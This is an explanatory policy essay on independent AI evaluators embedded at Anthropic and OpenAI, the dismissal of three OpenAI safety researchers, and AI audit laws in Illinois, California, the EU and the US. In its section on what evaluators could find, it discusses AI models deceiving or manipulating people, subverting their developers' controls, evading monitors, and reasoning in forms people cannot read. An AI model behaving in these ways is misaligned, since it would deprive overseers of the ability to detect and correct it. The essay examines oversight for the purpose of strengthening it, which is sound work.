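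In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, which adds access close to an employee's.

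OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which makes tools for studying the internal workings of models. The terms of the six agreements differ a good deal, and some remain unclear.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
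| People | Unclear; Faculty, its AI business, leads | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Length | Unclear | Unclear; began by October 2026 | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Unclear |
| Systems open to them | Fewer than METR's so far | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Relevant code, data and training results; selected public, unreleased and partly trained models | Partly trained models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Model internals, including during training |
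| Contact with staff | Unclear | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Unclear |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Unclear | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Who decides on further access | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, which can withhold data on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Unclear | OpenAI; Transluce will publish its requests and the answers | Unclear |
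| What the company can redact | Unclear, but publication rights are narrower than METR's | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
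| Appeal | Unclear | METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain in public how redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Unclear |

Both companies had offered outsiders less in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't say on their own authority whether OpenAI had redacted anything. At Anthropic, the older terms, which allowed a veto, still applied to METR's review of the misalignment chapter in the August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

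Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, but METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, not on behalf of a regulator with legal powers over the company.

### What each evaluator could find and publish

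Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and use some of their own tests. The staff will also work on at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it.

This restriction could hide an important difference. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in its released models but only 50% in a newer internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, and readers might wrongly assume that the tests work equally well on the newer model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so it would see both figures. It could press OpenAI to improve the tests, but the public would have to rely on the committee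 to do so.

Apollo's assessment centres on four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims suit an outside check because one clear counterexample would disprove at least three of them. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, especially for the claim about internal use. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so Apollo can't rule out an attempt by another model or in another month.

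Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the same finding independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this after finding the gap in the logs. Without the logs, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

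One fair reason for such a rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published claim would carry Apollo's authority. A formal attestation would also commit OpenAI to a statement that others could later hold against it. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, such as whether staff felt pressure to dismiss a warning, and these are the hardest things to establish by other means.

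METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring system, was only preliminarily agreed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces these terms from OpenAI's announcement. (He is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

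One training run is a narrow scope, but it may contain a great deal of evidence because METR can compare versions of the model from different stages. If a fault appears halfway through, METR might be able to connect it to what the model was being rewarded for at the time, while an outsider with only the finished model would have to guess at the connection.

At Anthropic, METR can look at far more, but not at the model's architecture, the basic design of the network. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason for this restriction. But the restriction could also matter for safety if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally, in a form people can't read. METR might then notice the effect in its tests but be unable to explain it.

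Goodfire's project is less like an audit. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug unwanted behaviour. They will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate for OpenAI's money, but helping OpenAI fix its problems is still a different job from judging it in public.

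### The open letter and AEF-1

On September 18, six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on how embedding should work. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage, as well as staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out their five conditions:

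- Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay must not depend on their findings.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a limited time.
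- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions should be for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Three of these conditions can be compared with individual agreements:

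| Agreement | Independent of the company? | Free to publish? | Access like a senior employee's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | No, because of other joint business | Less than METR | Not yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but not to model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Probably, but who pays is unclear | In part; OpenAI can remove supporting evidence | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Yes | In part | No |
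| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | In part; nothing on internal-only models | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful | Unclear | Unclear |

Accenture's agreement conflicts most clearly with the letter, because Accenture and Anthropic have other business together. The fee that Anthropic pays is not a conflict, since the letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its professionals through the group, and the two companies sell a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture business of its own, as a damaging audit of Enron could have cost Arthur Andersen its consulting fees.

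Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass, since it is a large firm with many other clients. But an evaluator can have a lot to lose without being dependent.

Anthropic has evaluators for both biology and loss of control, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. OpenAI chose more organisations, but all four are working on alignment and safeguards in training and internal use. None of the four agreements covers biological weapons or the safety of young users, so the pilot adds no outside evidence on those subjects.

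Protection against retaliation is harder to check, because even evaluators who take no fee need access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes the first report. Transluce's right to take disputes directly to the board committee helps with this, and comes closest to the free communication with boards demanded in the letter.

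The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how such conditions could become standard. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio's principles and METR's Frontier Risk Report were among its early uses, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Agreements are easier to compare when evaluators report their terms against the same list. But the signatories thought far more work was needed to make embedding effective.

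The new agreements with known lengths do at least give evaluators more time than AEF-1's guideline of 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks include nearly 30 working days, even with the Christmas holidays, and Apollo's four months include more than 80. The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, covered only 16 weekdays.

Some evaluators accepted less than they had asked for. In late September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Seven weeks after its September statement, Apollo agreed to scoped access and pre-approved interviews. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the open letter. Refusing limited access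 would have upheld the principle, but the public would have had no report. Both organisations present their pilots as first steps, and both insisted on the right to explain the pilots' limits in public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

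Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

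OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI didn't say publicly what the breach was, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

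Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. The former employees have an interest in clearing themselves, but they made specific statements that OpenAI could contradict. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for staying silent, but silence would also protect it if its case against them were weak. The two accounts also overlap, because an employee could believe that talking to METR was part of his job while the company believed he had shared more than he was authorised to.

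In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with outside researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with the main recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

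Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its staff may now be more cautious. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same, and may decide it's safest to tell an evaluator nothing beyond what is in the documents. Apollo's terms could add to this caution. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This helps OpenAI protect its secrets, but it also means that a worried employee who isn't on the list can't talk to Apollo in confidence. The open letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but it includes no such protection for the employees who help them.

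### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics of the November announcement focused on the phrase "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). Slack messages can show what people knew before an incident, while interviews depend on their memory of it. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

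Mother Jones objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had proposed that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

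OpenAI answered that it was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that mattered most. A spokesperson said that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

This reply is strongest on scope. Goodfire doesn't need the same files as Transluce, and a company that has never hosted outsiders for months may reasonably start with limited projects. The reply is weaker on publication, because AEF-1 and the open letter were both available as starting points, so the lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain why Transluce can't report on internal-only models. Nor does it explain why the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like",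 and it had no obvious reason to understate what it had negotiated.

On November 28, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. But he thought the pilot clearly fell short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI had linked the pilot to the White House accord on outside assessment without mentioning that pledge, which he took as a sign that the company might be retreating to the accord's weaker promise.

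The pilot may still lead to the access that Altman described. METR's terms at Anthropic improved from a full veto to narrow redactions within a few months, after negotiations in which Anthropic became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approves or declines, so its report should give some direct evidence of whether OpenAI is also becoming more open.

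## Laws and licensing schemes for AI auditors

Embedded evaluators need the company's consent, but a law can require an audit without it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of developers of the most advanced AI, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California followed in September with two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law. A White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary and isn't tied to a binding law.

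| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo checks | Developers with very large models and revenue over $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The six signatories |
| Who checks | A third party that the developer hires | Organisations that the state designates | From 2029, only registered auditors | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | An external auditor or evaluator |
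| Against what standard | The act's requirements and the developer's own safety rules | Methods the organisation proposes to the state | State law, using industry standards where they exist | The code's rules for testing each systemic risk | Whether the company's controls work |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Not set | Not set | For each new model, with exceptions | Not set |
| Who sees the findings | The public and the state, after redactions | Not set; the state gets a yearly report on methods | The audited company | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
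| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The organisation can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration | Fines under the EU's AI Act | No legal penalty |

### Illinois audits companies against their own rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, the developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. California and New York have similar laws on frameworks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no audit requirement in either.

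These developers will find it harder than New York City's employers to decide quietly that the law doesn't apply to them. From January 2027, each must file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of filers. Outsiders can't measure how much computing power went into a model, but they would notice if a well-known developer was missing from the list.

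The auditor judges whether the developer has followed the act, and doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, though its framework must explain how it sets them. One company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, while another might promise them only once a model can design a new one. Both can pass the audit by keeping their promises, although the second accepts much more risk.

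This kind of audit is still useful because auditors already know how to do much of it. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and ran them before launch. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime without human oversight or evaded control. An auditor would therefore have no duty to examine, for example, how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

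The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of whatever the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention access to the models themselves or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that repeating some of the company's tests is necessary, but the company could also argue that documents are enough. An audit based only on documents would fall short even of Level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because Level 1 includes queries to the system.

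The act forbids companies from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not list auditors among these recipients, and it is unclear whether the law protects an engineer who speaks frankly to one. An engineer might reasonably want to know this after the dismissals at OpenAI.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. It is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve one company or let the state strike off dishonest auditors. It also doesn't provide for anyone to re-check the auditor's work.

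Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. This gives the developer less control than OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could veto. But only the attorney general can sue under the act, and the attorney general has a right only to the redacted report. If a company removed evidence of a violation as a trade secret, the state would have to find that evidence another way.

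The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered, and a bad audit report doesn't stop a launch. However, a developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An audit finding could therefore give the attorney general a case, and customers would be able to read about it in the published version of the report.

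### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess can pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency will also write procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their work or let their cybersecurity lapse.

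A developer can ignore the scheme. If it hires an auditor and someone later sues it over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of the bill went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a legislative history, describes one under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 813* describes a later version that included a state commission and "advanced" safety standards. The signed law has no commission, no certificates and no presumption of reasonable care.

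AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Tests like SecureBio's may fall outside this definition of an audit, since they measure a model rather than a company's controls.

Auditors can register without passing a test of skill. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they supply their qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures. They must then follow rules on independence. For example, an auditor can't review its own work or assign someone who worked on the same subject for the audited company in the past 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit is under way, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends. An earlier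 version would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit.

Each report must describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. This is close to the disclosure Casper and colleagues wanted, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on independence and most of those on reports. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. Such firms carried out most of the EU platform audits in which *Beyond the Checkbox* found little technical depth. Small specialist evaluators may find registration harder to afford. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state estimate that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million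 a year. If 100 auditors had to cover that through their fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

California may still make audits compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

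### The EU's code and the White House accord

The EU published its code of practice in July 2025 to show developers of general-purpose AI how they could meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to test their models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and to have qualified independent evaluators test for it too. They must include any reports from these evaluators in their own reports to the EU's AI Office, or explain why there are none. Illinois's audit, by contrast, does not require outsiders to examine these risks.

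The code lets a developer skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

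Evaluators are scarce, so an exception of this kind is hard to avoid. But a company could also fail to find evaluators because it offered them too little time or access, and the AI Office would have to determine which was the cause. Since August 2026, the office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times Illinois's maximum for a first violation.

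President Donald Trump signed the one-page White House accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company commits to four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

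Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what a good audit is. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the accord creates no new legal requirements. A company could satisfy it by using either Accenture or METR as its auditor, and the public might never learn what either found. The board committee is the accord's most useful part, because bad news can reach it without going through the managers responsible for the launch.

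The accord's terms could later become law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September 2026. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires audits that are at least as strict. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

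### The dispute over competing verifiers

The early versions of SB 813 drew on a larger 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under their proposal, governments would license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Fathom, a nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar system. The California Senate Rules Committee's January 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, names Fathom as the bill's source.

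In a licensing scheme for AI auditors, the government decides what result it wants, for example that no model gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon. It licenses several verifiers, which work out how to test for that result. A developer picks a verifier and needs its certificate. The government withdraws a verifier's licence if the verifier's clients turn out to be unsafe. Under Fathom's plan, developers join by choice and get partial protection from lawsuits in return. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers penalise their clients.

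Supporters of competition between private verifiers argue that legislators know what they want to prevent but not how to test for it, and that a test written into law soon goes out of date. A private verifier can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests within days. If one verifier finds a faster way to detect hidden faults, it will attract clients, and its rivals will have to improve. Freedman also hopes that verifiers could "insulate the facts" about AI from politics.

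Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that being safe hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. He mainly objects that developers would choose whichever verifier passed them most quickly and cheaply, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. A verifier that required more than the government's minimum would lose clients.

The disagreement depends on how much of the harm a developer would have to pay for, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. A thorough verifier charges $1 million and finds 80% of such flaws, while a quick one charges $300,000 and finds 40%. The developer fixes whatever they find. Choosing the thorough verifier cuts the chance of harm by 4 percentage points, which is worth $20 million to society. If the developer would have to pay for only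 $10 million of the harm, the better audit is worth $400,000 to it, less than the extra $700,000 fee, so it would hire the quick verifier. If it had to pay for $50 million, the better audit would be worth $2 million, and it would hire the thorough one.

Competition can reward good verifiers if developers bear enough of the cost of their failures. Fathom's protection from lawsuits would reduce the share they bear, weakening the incentive the system needs. Customers could supply that incentive instead, but Scholl doubts they will. Building buyers want strict fire codes because they could die in a fire, whereas many AI customers might see light oversight as a sign that the developer had concentrated on features.

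The threat of losing a licence would help most with common failures. If one verifier's clients had twice as many fraud cases as another's, the government could see this within a year. Catastrophes are too rare to compare verifiers this way. After ten years without one, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk would still be about 26%, so a clean record would hardly distinguish a careful verifier from a careless one. Penalties may also be small even when the failure is obvious. Scholl cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined $745,000.

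Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. It might not, because a government could pay verifiers for accuracy, as Gujarat's reform did, or give more work to those that found more planted faults in blind tests, though the choice of faults would affect the results.

Scholl's argument is stronger against Illinois's law than against California's. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit and lets them choose the auditor, while California ended up not requiring audits, so its developers have little reason to shop around. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

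### Testing by governments

A government that tests models itself doesn't need to win clients. It can also use classified intelligence about attackers, and it could give itself a legal right of access. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a public body can produce unwelcome findings.

A US executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Drafts had set 90 days. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over AEF-1's guideline.

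But a government can be as secretive as a company. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish the framework officials use to review these models. Without it, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers test or what would count as a failure. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may also be reluctant to announce that a leading model is unsafe.

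Public and private testing can work together. Government staff could re-check a random sample of private audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would take far fewer people than testing every model.

### Whether audit standards are premature

Other critics think it's too early for any compulsory audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). Software companies have an interest in avoiding that expense. Cotra of METR has no such interest, but has also argued that the science is too young for talk of "auditing".

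The laws give some support to this view. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial accounts, but no comparable set exists for AI catastrophes. California requires industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". So an auditor could comply with either law while using a method that most experts consider weak.

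Early rules might also entrench poor methods. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when a law requires an assessment. Assessors may then struggle to get staff to cooperate with deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that companies will run tests for show unless the law makes strong demands.

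Both could be right about different kinds of audit. A legislature can already require an auditor to check whether a company did what it promised, which takes documents and interviews more than new science. It has much less basis for requiring a certificate that a model won't deceive its developers. Illinois's audit is mostly of the first kind, which makes it easier to defend as timely but limits what it can prove. If legislatures wait, though, auditors are unlikely to develop good standards for records that no company has to show them.

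### What experts and the public want

AI experts broadly supported third-party audits as early as 2023. That year, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the leading developers should commission third-party audits of their models. Experts who favour regulation may have been more likely to reply, but support would have been about 54% even if everyone who didn't reply had disagreed.

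More recent evidence of expert opinion comes mainly from people who chose to speak up. Jefferson Public Radio reported that by October 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations. Neither figure counts those that declined. Some signatories work for evaluators, which would gain clients or influence from such rules.

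In a spring 2026 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, roughly three in four Californians thought the government should require testing of advanced AI models. This result doesn't show whether they want private auditors, government inspectors or the companies themselves to do the testing.

Legislators can take these survey results as evidence that audit laws would be popular and that experts would help write them, but not as evidence that audits work. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed the experts, hardly anyone had audited an advanced AI model, so the experts were endorsing a largely untested idea.
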